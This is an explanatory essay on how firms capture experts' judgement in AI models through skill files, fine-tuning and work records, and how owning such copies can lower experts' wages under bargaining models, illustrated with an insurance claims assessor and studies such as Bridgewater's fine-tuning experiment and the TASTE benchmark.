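# Expert Judgement Captured in AI Models and the Bargaining Power of Workers

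## The claim and the economics behind it

Companies now train AI systems on records of how their most skilled employees work, such as the calls they take, the drafts they correct, and the cases they approve or refuse. The result may be a trained model, a software agent, or a skill file, which is a set of written instructions, examples and tools that an AI agent loads to do a job in a particular way. Each copies some of an expert's judgement, and its owner can use it when the expert is not there. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, named this process "expertise capture". Researchers disagree about how it affects the experts. Some argue that it moves bargaining power from workers to whoever owns the tool. Others expect AI to increase what people can do with their expertise, and to open skilled work to people who could not do it before.

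In a hypothetical case, a senior claims assessor at an insurance company has spent twenty years deciding which claims to pay, refuse or send to an investigator. She can tell from a repair invoice and a few photographs that something is wrong, often before she can say what. The insurer trains a model on every file she handles, along with her notes and her corrections to junior colleagues' decisions. A year later, a junior assessor settles a claim using the model's recommendation, which is close to the one the senior assessor would have given. She still has all her expertise, but when she next asks for a raise, the insurer can compare her salary with the cost of a junior assessor and the model.

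Vendors already offer something close to this. Carl Wocke runs Merlynn Intelligence Technologies, which builds what it calls digital twins of experts. In a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Carl Wocke on cloning human expertise, the ethics of digital twins* (2025), Wocke listed claims adjudication among their uses. Wocke said experts tend to fear for their jobs at first, but the twin "amplifies your value to the organization". Wocke also said that the employer would typically own the twin, and had no answer to what should happen to it when the employee leaves. These admissions are more credible than the reassurance because Wocke sells the product.

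### Why employers rent expertise

An insurer cannot buy an assessor's judgement outright, as it could a building, because the judgement stays with her. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, describe employers as having to "rent" expertise by employing people period by period. One reason is that an employer does not know what expertise to ask for in a contract until it has watched a skilled person work. Another is that the insurer cannot guarantee a job for life and the assessor cannot promise never to leave, so they renegotiate, and she still has the expertise each time.

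Recording her work changes this. Cullen and colleagues split a worker's productivity into a direct part, such as customers served or documents written, and an indirect part, the value of what a model can learn from the records. They call the recorded part of a worker's know-how her "knowledge supply". When the assessor settles a dozen claims, the insurer also gets a dozen worked examples. Each settlement is useful once, but the examples stay useful for as long as a model trained on them does, which may be well after she retires.

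In this sense, value is separated from daily labour, because some of what she produces no longer depends on her turning up. The course description for Harvard Business School's *Navigating Your Worth* (2026) goes further, describing a model of a person's expertise that is "disembodied, scaled, recombined and sold like an asset". It adds that data about someone's work can be worth more than the work itself, but gives no figures.

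Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, reject the view that her salary paid for the examples too. They argue that workers sell their labour without handing over the judgement they have built up through practice. But the insurer also has a case, because it supplied the claims, colleagues and computer systems through which she became good at the job. Ekelhart and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with what workers lose, concede that this kind of expertise is a joint product and that an individual cannot simply claim to own it.

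### What makes expertise worth paying for

The labour economist David Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competence needed for a particular task. It earns a premium only when it is both necessary for the task and relatively scarce. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) illustrates this with two jobs that consist of preventing collisions. In 2022, median pay was $132,250 for US air traffic controllers and $33,380 for school crossing guards. The guards' work is necessary because children's safety depends on it, but almost any adult can learn it in a few days, while a controller needs years of study and apprenticeship. The gap has persisted, with Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, giving newer figures of about $145,000 for controllers and $40,000 for crossing guards and people who direct traffic around roadworks.

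A copy of the assessor's judgement doesn't change the first condition, because the insurer still has to tell good claims from bad ones, but it makes that judgement less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues use the phrase "commodification of expertise" for cases where a cheap machine substitute reduces the market value of a scarce skill. They give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors because they saved time but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it threatened to make crafting stories cheap. Both technologies automate something, but screenwriters are paid for knowing how to build a story rather than for the hours they spend typing.

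For a long time, expert knowledge stayed scarce because much of it was hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Know-how that a person can use but not fully explain is called tacit knowledge. People ride bicycles without knowing the physics, and recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to say how. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has spelled out, so it could not do a task whose steps nobody could state, however easily people did it. Economists call this Polanyi's Paradox. The limit on programs gave managers, doctors and lawyers much of their protection from earlier computers.

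Codification means turning know-how into a form that others can use without the person who has it. A manual, the most familiar form, can hold only what its author manages to explain, but a machine learning model can also pick up unexplained patterns from examples. A claims assessor does not have to say why an invoice looked wrong if the files show ten thousand invoices and what she did about each. It is less clear how much know-how can be captured this way. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025), in *The Paradox of Professional Input*, borrow a distinction from the sociologist Harry Collins between relational tacit knowledge, which passes between people as they work together, and somatic tacit knowledge, which sits in the body, like a surgeon's touch. They expect AI to absorb relational knowledge, which is most of what a claims assessor knows, much more readily than somatic knowledge.

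Much workplace know-how could be written down but hasn't been, so it isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 employed Americans, and more than 80% said they had expertise in dealing with clients that was not in their employer's documents and training materials. These answers are self-reported, and the question did not distinguish expertise people could not explain from expertise they had never explained.

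### A bargain with no AI in it

An assessor has bargaining power when her judgement is scarce. How much that raises her pay depends on the alternatives she and her employer each have if they can't agree.

Suppose her work is worth $180,000 a year to the insurer, counting every cost except her own pay. The best job she could get elsewhere pays $80,000. If she leaves, her desk stands empty and brings in nothing. These fallbacks, $80,000 for her and zero for the insurer, are the two sides' outside options: what each gets if they reach no agreement. Any salary between $80,000 and $180,000 leaves both better off than parting, so there is a gain of $100,000 to divide. The bargaining weight is the share of that gain that goes to the worker, a number between 0 and 1. If it is one half, then:

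pay = $80,000 + 0.5 × ($180,000 − $80,000 − $0) = $130,000

Economists call the $50,000 she earns above her next-best job a rent, which is a different sense of the word from "renting" expertise. The insurer keeps the other $50,000. Cullen and colleagues start from a simpler version in which both outside options are zero, so the wage is the bargaining weight times the worker's output.

Now suppose a firm of freelance loss adjusters offers to take over her files, which would leave the insurer $40,000 a year after paying the firm's bill. The insurer turns the offer down because employing her is worth more. But its outside option has risen from zero to $40,000, so the gain from agreement shrinks to $60,000 and her pay under the same formula is $110,000. The offer lowers her pay by $20,000 even though the insurer rejected it, she settles claims as well as before, and her bargaining weight is still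 one half.

In ordinary speech, "bargaining power" covers two different things, the weight and the outside options. Labour law or a tight job market can shift the weight. The argument about copies mainly concerns the employer's outside option, which can change a salary without anyone losing a job. Acemoglu and colleagues mention in a footnote that firms can use automation this way, to weaken workers' bargaining power and raise profits without increasing output.

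### Five links

The case for a shift of power from experts to owners is a chain of five propositions, any of which can fail.

1. A company can capture the expert's judgement. The assessor's files have to contain enough of what she does for a model to reproduce her decisions. If she settles the hard cases over the telephone, the files may show the outcome and none of the grounds.

2. The copy works without her. Qian and Yu stress that agents can call on a skill file again and again with no further involvement from the person behind it. But fraudsters change their methods, and a model that needs her corrections every month has not replaced her. Wocke, too, describes the digital twin as tied to the expert, whose decisions evolve.

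3. The copy improves the employer's outside option. In the wage model of Cullen and colleagues, it lets the firm produce something even when the expert's position goes unfilled, whether the AI does the work alone or helps a less skilled employee do it. If only an assessor as good as she is can use the model safely, it makes her more valuable. Autor expects many tools to be like this, and compares them to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time and endangers a home hobbyist.

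4. Someone other than the expert owns the copy. Ekelhart and colleagues find that the infrastructure usually runs under the control of an employer or a platform. A self-employed assessor, however, might commission a copy of herself and hire it out to several insurers at once.

5. The owner keeps the gain. The insurer has to hold on to what it saves. If its rivals can buy a similar model, competition may push the saving through to policyholders, and if only one AI company can supply the model, that company may take the saving in fees.

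The outcome depends on which step in the argument fails. If the model never gets good enough, the assessor's salary stays the same. If she owns the model, she collects the gain herself. If every insurer can buy the same model, she may still lose her economic rent, but the gain goes to motorists through cheaper premiums.

The assessor's own employer doesn't have to do the copying. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a labour market in which AI vendors codify most tacit work whatever a single firm does, because they learn from all their customers. Only the rest, such as knowledge of particular clients and old computer systems, has to come from the firm's own senior staff. If this model is right, the price of the assessor's judgement could fall even if she refused to let anyone record her.

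### Pay, control and profit

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a much stronger version of the claim, describing the conversion of expert experience into digital capital as "a structural transfer of wealth from Labor to Capital". A transfer implies that one side loses what the other gains. Whether experts lose pay, whether they lose control of their work and whether owners profit are separate questions.

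A loss of pay for the assessor does not necessarily mean a loss for workers in general, because the junior who can now settle difficult claims may earn more. Acemoglu and colleagues classify such tools as "expertise-leveling" and expect them to produce winners and losers among workers, with no clear effect on labour's share of income.

Workers can lose control over their work without losing pay. The assessor might keep her $130,000 and spend her days approving a model's recommendations, with a manager asking for an explanation whenever she departs from them. In 1911 the American management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted managers to have this kind of control, with written instructions for every workman. Workers can also lose control over copies of their expertise. After the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, a developer published a skill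 file, built from Zhang's books and interviews, that was meant to answer questions in his voice. Zhang no longer had wages to lose, but Qian and Yu report that people argued over whether the file was a new form of appropriation. Living workers seem to care about both pay and control. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how people share what they know with AI systems and with human colleagues, found that they considered both the possible loss of professional value and how much say they would keep over later use.

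Profit gets the least attention. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, complains that debate about AI and work has centred on what the technology can do to jobs and neglected who takes the returns. In the bargain with the freelancers, the insurer gained exactly the $20,000 that the assessor lost, but only because nothing else changed. With a copy, the two sums need not match, because it costs money to build and run, it may raise output, and competitors may have one too. The insurer could even profit at no cost to the assessor, if the model were good enough to check the small claims the insurer used to pay unread but not good enough to check the claims she handles.

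## How an expert's judgement gets into a model

An insurer that wants a model to copy its senior claims assessor's judgement can ask her to explain in writing how she works. It can also ask her only for her verdicts on example claims, or train the model on recordings of her ordinary work, which takes no extra effort from her. Each method misses something, and what it misses affects how far the insurer can do without her.

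### Written instructions and skill files

A skill file does not change the AI model. The model follows the file's instructions alongside what it learned in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for making such files, according to *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. The expert's explanation becomes a document that a colleague can read and correct.

People can make these files about themselves. The news site Sixth Tone reported in 2026 on an employee of the Chinese search company Baidu who built an AI version of himself before leaving. Someone who builds his own copy chooses what goes into it, and has less say if somebody else uses a program like colleague.skill to assemble it from his old messages and documents.

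Software can also draw a skill out of people who have never written one. For *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, published in October 2026, researchers in Singapore and the United States recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. Each worked through a simulated problem from their own field. In the sales problem, a customer would renew only at a larger discount than the salesperson could authorize, and granting it might lead other customers to expect the same. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers.

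A small language model then extracted separate points of knowledge from all this material and sorted them into facts, procedures and conditions. In the discount case, a fact might be the approval limit, a procedure might be how to request an exception, and a condition might be the point at which setting a precedent matters more than keeping the customer. Participants could change or delete any point, but they generally made few revisions. The extraction may have been accurate, but it is also hard to notice that a list leaves out something you have never put into words.

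The researchers had told half the participants that AI systems would reuse the material and the other half that human professionals would. In the human-reuse group, 30 of 31 people agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI-reuse group (76.7%). With only eight refusals in total, the size of the gap is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be chance alone. The results were broadly similar when the researchers asked for contributions to a real repository instead of an imagined one.

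People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, rating this loss 4.07 on a seven-point scale, against 3.10 in the human group. Five of them raised the risk of replacement, compared with one in the human group. They would have been more willing to contribute if they were credited for reuse and could later correct or withdraw their contributions. Most still agreed, including many who saw the risk.

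Both groups worried most about lost context. One participant thought the extracted skills would be good enough for "simple, straight forward conversations" but not for anything that required interpreting nuance. Of the 23 people who let AI systems reuse their material, 87% released their finished work and the same share released their written reasoning, but only 65% released their conversations. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for how well the experts' judgement is copied, because the researchers had added the conversations to bring out practical knowledge that the written answers lacked.

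Experts also leave things out without meaning to. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) compare a novice nurse with an experienced one. The novice follows a checklist of things someone could specify in advance, such as vital-sign thresholds and medication times. The experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing, colour or mood, often before the monitors register it. Rousse and Scapini follow Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which people stop relying on explicit rules as they become expert. If that is right, an expert who writes out her rules may be describing how a less skilled person would do the job. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s when they built expert systems from specialists' rules.

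The expertise researcher Fernand Gobet is a critic of the Dreyfus account. He argues that experts quickly recognise patterns they have stored in memory and use them to guide a search through the options. His view should encourage anyone trying to copy an expert's judgement into a model, because machine learning is good at finding patterns in examples. His view gives less reason to think that experts can state those patterns when asked.

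Explaining how to do a task can also take longer than doing it. Global Neighbours describes a Stanford student, Xu Kejia, who took an internship writing animation scripts at a large Chinese technology company. She found that her real task was teaching an AI to write in a more human way, and said that writing the scripts herself was often faster. The teaching might still be worthwhile for the company, which could use the results after her internship ended.

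### Marked examples

Fine-tuning doesn't require the expert to explain her judgement. She gives verdicts on cases, and further training adjusts an existing model until its answers resemble hers. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment that compared fine-tuning with written instructions on the same tasks. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* explains that investors receive large amounts of news, research and email every day. They can read it easily, but making many small decisions about what deserves attention takes skill and time.

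The researchers chose six tasks. Three involved judging relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The other three involved separating fresh analysis from boilerplate, standard text that recurs across documents. In one, the model had to say whether a research document contained any one-off analysis and, if so, on which page it ended. In the other two, it had to find where the boilerplate began in a document or an email.

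Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, of two newspaper stories about Donald Trump, they marked the one about his claim to Greenland as irrelevant and the one about US shares falling after a threat of new tariffs on China as relevant. Both stories combine geopolitics with finance, so a rule about subject matter would not separate them.

The researchers began with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. Given a prompt that only stated each task, these models matched the investors' answers about 50% of the time. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and suggested changing some of the questions. For example, a small company's stock market launch is financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore replaced a yes-or-no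 question about relevance with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Changes like these raised accuracy to the mid-70s. Software that searches automatically for better prompts added nothing, and the best model reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

To train a model of their own, the researchers needed a large set of correctly labelled documents. They first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts, and models trained on those labels did badly. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Having investors label everything again would have been expensive, so the researchers used a model to find the labels worth checking:

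1. They trained a model on the vendors' labels.
2. They ran the trained model on the same documents it had just learned from.
3. Wherever its answer differed from the vendor's label, they sent the document to an investor, who decided.
4. They used the corrected labels to train the final model, and tested it on documents they had kept out of training.

This works because a model learns the regularities in its examples more easily than the exceptions. If it cannot reproduce a label that was in its own training data, either the document is a hard one or the labeller made a mistake. Suppose the vendors label 10,000 documents and the model disagrees with 1,500 of the labels. The investors then read 1,500 documents instead of 10,000, and most of their time goes to the cases where they know something the vendors' staff did not. (These numbers are only an illustration. The companies do not publish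 the real ones.)

The method catches labels that are out of line with the rest, so it can miss an error that all the labellers share. If the vendors' staff had consistently marked every stock market launch as interesting, the model would have learned to agree with them, so no investor would have seen those documents.

For the final model, the researchers started from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same document, a program scores each against the label, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. A standard version of this method raised accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best frontier model with expert-written instructions.

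Three changes to the training made up the difference. The researchers gave the model one batch of examples from each task in turn instead of mixing tasks within a batch, which added about 12 percentage points. They added another 10 by changing the formula that limits how far any one answer can push the model. They also discouraged the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which they called the teacher, by subtracting a penalty from its score:

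r = reward − β × average(log-probability under the student − log-probability under the teacher)

The student is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Every 20 steps, the student replaced the teacher, but only if it had just achieved the highest score so far on a separate set of test documents. Updating the teacher added about 3 points compared with keeping the original model as teacher throughout.

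| Model and method | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Frontier models, expert-written prompts | mid-70s; best model 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard training | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, full training method | 84.7% |

The trained model scored 84.7% and the best frontier model 78.2%, which means the trained model made 29.8% fewer errors. It was also 13.8 times cheaper to run per task because it is smaller. That figure excludes the cost of training and of the investors' time, so the overall saving depends on how many documents the company processes with the model.

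The results suggest that the investors had knowledge they could apply but could not put into a prompt. The final model needed both their corrections and the engineers' work on the training method, because the vendors' labels produced a poor model and standard training on Qwen did worse than a good prompt.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the companies ran the evaluation themselves and both have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service the researchers used. "Accuracy" means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. The companies don't report how often two investors agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how close 84.7% is to the best possible score.

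Half the tasks also involve spotting boilerplate, which has little to do with taste in investments. For the three relevance tasks, the researchers also report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that were relevant with the share of relevant documents that the model found. This score was already 89% after standard training and rose only to 93% with the full method, so much of the later improvement may have come from getting better at spotting boilerplate.

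The frontier models in the comparison are now old. The newest one the companies name is GPT 5.4, which cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. Neither company appears to have published a retest with the much stronger models released later in 2026, and one of those might beat 84.7% with just a good prompt. But a stronger general model would still need information about what a particular firm wants. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee. Those tasks were different from Bridgewater's, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the 6.5-point gap remains.

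### Recordings of ordinary work

Labelling takes up an expert's time, and she knows she is doing it. Records of her normal work require no extra time from her, and a company can collect them without her noticing, so it may not need her active cooperation. Customer-support software has learned from past chats between agents and customers, and Meta has started to collect employees' keystrokes and clicks to train AI. A hospital could use clinical notes in the same way.

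To learn from such records, a model needs the information the expert had and what she did with it. But a record of a decision doesn't show whether the decision was good. An investor who labels an article has considered her answer, whereas a claims file also includes decisions made in a hurry. The company can use outcomes to separate good decisions from bad ones, but some outcomes never become known. If the assessor refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer may never learn whether the claim was honest.

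A recording can also miss what the expert noticed. Suppose the experienced nurse calls a doctor twenty minutes before the first alarm because a patient's colour looks wrong. The chart may show only normal readings, the call and then the alarm. A model trained on such charts can learn that nurses sometimes call doctors when the readings are normal, but it can't learn which patients they call about. More charts of the same kind would not help, though cameras might capture some of what the nurse saw.

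A company in Shandong, China, has tried copying an employee from records like these. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that the gaming and media company used a former employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits to make an AI avatar that would take over the job. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), she was a human resources specialist who had agreed to the copying and apparently found it "kind of fun". The copy answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions.

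That is one colleague's opinion of one early system, and a better model with the same records would probably do more. But some of a human resources specialist's work is unlikely to be in the records. In the simulation that *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* used for this profession, an employee complains privately about a manager and asks that nobody file or disclose the complaint. A specialist who handled this well might leave almost no record for a copy to learn from.

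### From sorting documents to deciding what to do

Deciding which articles to read is a much simpler task than deciding what to buy. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the article, describes the filtering as "one of the simplest tasks" its analysts routinely perform. The fund's larger aim is to build an artificial investor that can match or beat its human experts at everything they do. The companies say their approach has worked on tasks beyond the six, but they have not published results for investment decisions.

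An investor can say within seconds whether an article is worth reading, so a company can collect thousands of reliable labels. Investment decisions are harder to label reliably, because their results may take years to arrive and luck can make a poor decision look like a good one. A model that missorts 15 in 100 articles wastes some reading time and hides a few useful stories, but the same error rate in large investments could be ruinous.

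Scientific research has a similar problem, because it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

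The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The test had so few pairs that each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing the chosen answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, human accuracy was 83%.

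Part of Fable 5's shortfall seems to come from giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, a habit that has little to do with taste. The models did this when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, despite the scoring guide's instruction to readers not to focus on it. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

TASTE does not test fine-tuning, the method that worked at Bridgewater, because nobody had trained these models on the researchers' judgements. Baig and colleagues came closest when they put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they were often using shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The frontier models at Bridgewater also did poorly with plain prompts, so fine-tuning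 might raise scores on TASTE too, although ten people's opinions of 135 proposals would be little training data.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. These models probably had not learned from Baig and colleagues' labels either, since the researchers share them only on request. The rerun is evidence that general progress does not automatically bring a model closer to a particular group's preferences, but it does not show whether training on those preferences would.

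Choosing between finished proposals is only one part of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models picked the right topics but rarely proposed the specific approaches the scientists chose. When experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the scientists' most on chance of success.

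TASTE also found that, before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Sometimes a researcher had misread a proposal. More often they disagreed about how well a technique would work, or about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Better training would not remove disagreements like these. A laboratory that wanted to copy its researchers' taste would first have to decide whose taste to copy, and colleagues with similar experience might reject many of the model's choices.

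## How a company-owned copy lowers the expert's wage

An offer from freelance loss adjusters can lower the senior assessor's pay even if the insurer turns it down. A copy of her judgement, which the insurer builds from her files, can do the same even if it isn't as good as she is.

Cullen and colleagues model this situation mathematically in a September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*, which they revised in March 2026. According to a summary in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the revision keeps the same mechanism, in which workers may hold back now because they expect the AI they help train to weaken their position later.

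### A bargain in two years

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, which are easiest to think of as this year and next year. Each year runs in the same order:

1. The firm bargains with each worker separately over whether to employ her and at what wage.
2. Each worker with a job decides how much of her know-how to contribute.
3. The workers produce their output and the firm pays them.

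Between the two years, the firm trains an AI system on what the workers contributed in the first.

The firm can't specify know-how in a contract, and neither side can bind itself for the future. These two limits are why employers rent expertise, and they also make the order of events matter. The firm and the expert therefore agree on this year's wage before she decides how much to reveal, and they bargain again once the firm has a copy of her expertise.

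Let θ be what the worker produces when she uses all her know-how, γ her bargaining weight, and α what the firm could produce in her job without her. For an insurer, α would be net of costs. If a junior assessor using the model does work worth 90, and the assessor's pay and the software cost 30 in total, α is 60.

If the firm and the worker agree on a wage next year, the firm gets θ from her desk, or α if the copy is better than she is. If they don't agree, it gets α. The gain from agreement is therefore θ − α, or nothing once the copy is as good as she is. Cullen and colleagues set the value of her alternatives to zero, so her wage is simply her share of that gain:

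wage = γ × (θ − α) if α is less than θ, and 0 otherwise

Without a copy, α is zero and the expert's wage is γθ. If she produces 100 and her bargaining weight is 0.5, she earns 50. With a copy worth 60, she earns 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. She still produces 100, but the firm now keeps 80 of it instead of 50.

In this example, the firm never uses the copy to settle claims. Output stays at 100, so the firm gains exactly the 30 that the expert loses. An insurer could rationally spend up to 30 a year per desk on a copy it never intends to use. The copy adds to output only when α is above 100. If α is 120, the desk produces 120 and the firm keeps all of it.

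As long as the copy is worse than the worker, she loses γ × α, so workers with more bargaining weight lose more. If her bargaining weight were 0.8, the same copy would cut her wage from 80 to 32.

### Why experts hold back

Once she and the firm have agreed on this year's wage, anything she reveals can only affect next year's. In the model, she chooses how much know-how to contribute, k, to make this sum as large as possible:

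this year's wage − cost of hiding(k) + ψ × γ × (θ − α(k))

The last part is next year's wage, which can't fall below zero, and ψ is the weight she gives it. Cullen and colleagues allow ψ to exceed 1, which makes sense if "next year" stands for the rest of her career. Hiding takes effort, because she has to keep conversations off the company's systems or do part of her work where nobody can log it.

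Whether holding back is worth the effort depends on what her colleagues share. Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' contributions are substitutes, meaning that the more the system has learned from other people, the less one more person's records add. Suppose the insurer employs two equally good assessors, and the quality of the copy depends only on the better of their two sets of records. The copy is worth 60 if at least one of them shares everything and 20 if both hold back. Holding back takes each of them effort worth 10.

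An assessor will hold back if her colleague does. She then earns 40 next year, or 30 after subtracting the effort of holding back, while sharing would leave her with 20. If her colleague shares everything, the copy is worth 60 whatever the assessor does, so she shares too, because sharing leaves her with 20 and holding back would leave her with 10.

Secretive and open offices can therefore both last. Cullen and colleagues prove this for the general case in which a worker's best contribution never falls as her colleagues contribute more. An employer that wants the records might do well to start with the workers who least mind contributing.

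Theorem 5.5 covers the case where hiding know-how costs a worker nothing. Any know-how she reveals would lower her wage next year, so nobody reveals any. The AI then has nothing to learn from, and next year's wages are what they would have been without it. But workers in the paper's model can't use know-how at work while hiding it, so the firm produces nothing in the first year, and both the firm and its workers end up worse off than if the technology had never existed.

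| Per desk | Worker, this year | Worker, next year | Firm, this year | Firm, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Copy worth 60, nobody hides anything | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Copy possible, hiding is free | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If hiding is free, the firm gets 50 over the two years, compared with 100 if it could make a binding promise never to train on the records. An informal promise wouldn't help, because the firm would profit from breaking it once it had the records.

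No real office would go to the extreme the theorem describes, since an assessor who settled no claims would soon lose her job. The size of the effect also depends on treating output and teaching as the same thing, but an assessor can settle a claim properly and write almost nothing about why. The insurer then loses training data but keeps most of this year's output. In Cullen and colleagues' survey experiment, workers who learned how such training works became less willing to document what they do, but hardly more likely to say they would work more slowly or less well. In practice, the insurer is therefore likely to get a worse copy and less detailed files, with a much smaller loss of output.

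### Charging for know-how in advance

An expert who expects to earn 20 next year might ask for more this year. Whether she gets it depends on whether the firm could build the copy without her.

Suppose she is the firm's only assessor and cannot hide what she knows. If she turns down the job this year, the firm gets no records and will have to pay her 50 next year. If she takes it, next year's wage falls to 20. She therefore needs an extra 30 this year, which the firm can afford because it will save 30 next year. Under Cullen and colleagues' equations, she earns 80 this year and 20 next year. If both years count equally, the total is 100, the same as without a copy.

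She can earn even more if her records are also useful in her colleagues' jobs. Suppose she has ten colleagues who each produce 100, and a copy trained on her records alone would be worth 60 in everyone's job. Each colleague's wage would fall from 50 to 20 next year, saving the firm 300. The firm can't make that saving without her, so she can bargain for half of it. By the same equations, she earns 230 this year and 20 next year, or 250 in total. Her colleagues together lose 300, half of which goes to her and half to the firm.

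Cullen and colleagues briefly mention that a worker with crucial data might earn a high early wage because her data lets others produce more. In this example nobody produces more than before, and her high early wage comes out of what the company saves by cutting her colleagues' pay.

If any one of the eleven experts' records would be enough, the firm doesn't need any particular person's, so none of them can charge for theirs. Each earns 50 this year and 20 next year, even if they expect the drop. So experts lose most when their know-how duplicates what their colleagues have already revealed.

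A call centre with thousands of similar conversations on file probably doesn't need those of any one agent. But a company that wants one particular person's judgement may have to pay that person for it. Bridgewater couldn't get a good model from labels by people who weren't investment experts, and the safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed with each other about which proposals were good.

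This example assumes the expert can't hide anything. If she can, she could accept the 230 and keep her best methods to herself, and a firm that expected this wouldn't offer 230. One solution would be a bonus that depends on how well the copy performs, but the economic model rules this out because its contracts can't depend on how much a worker contributes. In practice, Bridgewater could measure how often its AI model agreed with its investors, so an employer could pay for at least some of what an expert teaches.

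### When other employers want her

A worker whose alternatives are worth nothing will accept any wage above zero. This is why nobody in Cullen and colleagues' main results loses a job next year, however good the copy is. With a positive outside option b, the formula is the same as in the bargain with the freelance loss adjusters:

wage = b + γ × (θ − α − b)

Suppose a second insurer has no copy and would pay her 50. Without a copy at her own firm, she earns 50 + 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 75. Once her employer has a copy worth 60, it will pay at most 40 to keep her, because she adds only 100 − 60 = 40. She leaves for the job at 50, and the copy does her old work, though less well than she did. Setting her outside option to zero therefore overstates how far her pay can fall and misses the possibility that she loses her job.

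Now suppose the second insurer also has a copy worth 60, so it would pay her only 20. Her own employer can then keep her for 20 + 0.5 × (100 − 60 − 20) = 30. She keeps her job but earns less than she did after losing it in the previous example. The number of employers with a copy may matter more to an expert than the quality of any one copy. The danger is greatest if AI vendors learn from all their customers, as in Catrinescu's model.

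As long as some employers have no copy, they may also compete for her. She would add 100 at such a firm and only 40 at her own, so her own firm would probably lose a bidding war for her. How much this protects her depends on how much of her know-how is useful elsewhere. For example, knowing which repair shops inflate their invoices may be worth little to an insurer that uses different shops.

Evidence from German manufacturing suggests that unions and the availability of other jobs affect workers' bargaining power. Byambasuren (2025) estimated that workers at an average manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker and workers faced geographical barriers to changing jobs. Because this finding concerns routine workers and robots, it may not apply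 to experts, who often have better alternatives.

### When the expert and the copy work together

At each desk in Cullen and colleagues' model, the firm uses either the worker's output or the copy's, whichever is larger. This assumption makes sense for an insurer with a fixed number of claims to settle, but a hospital with a long waiting list could have its best radiologist and her copy reading scans at the same time. If she left, the hospital would lose all of her output, because the copy would already be in use. α would then no longer affect the bargain, and her wage would stay at 50.

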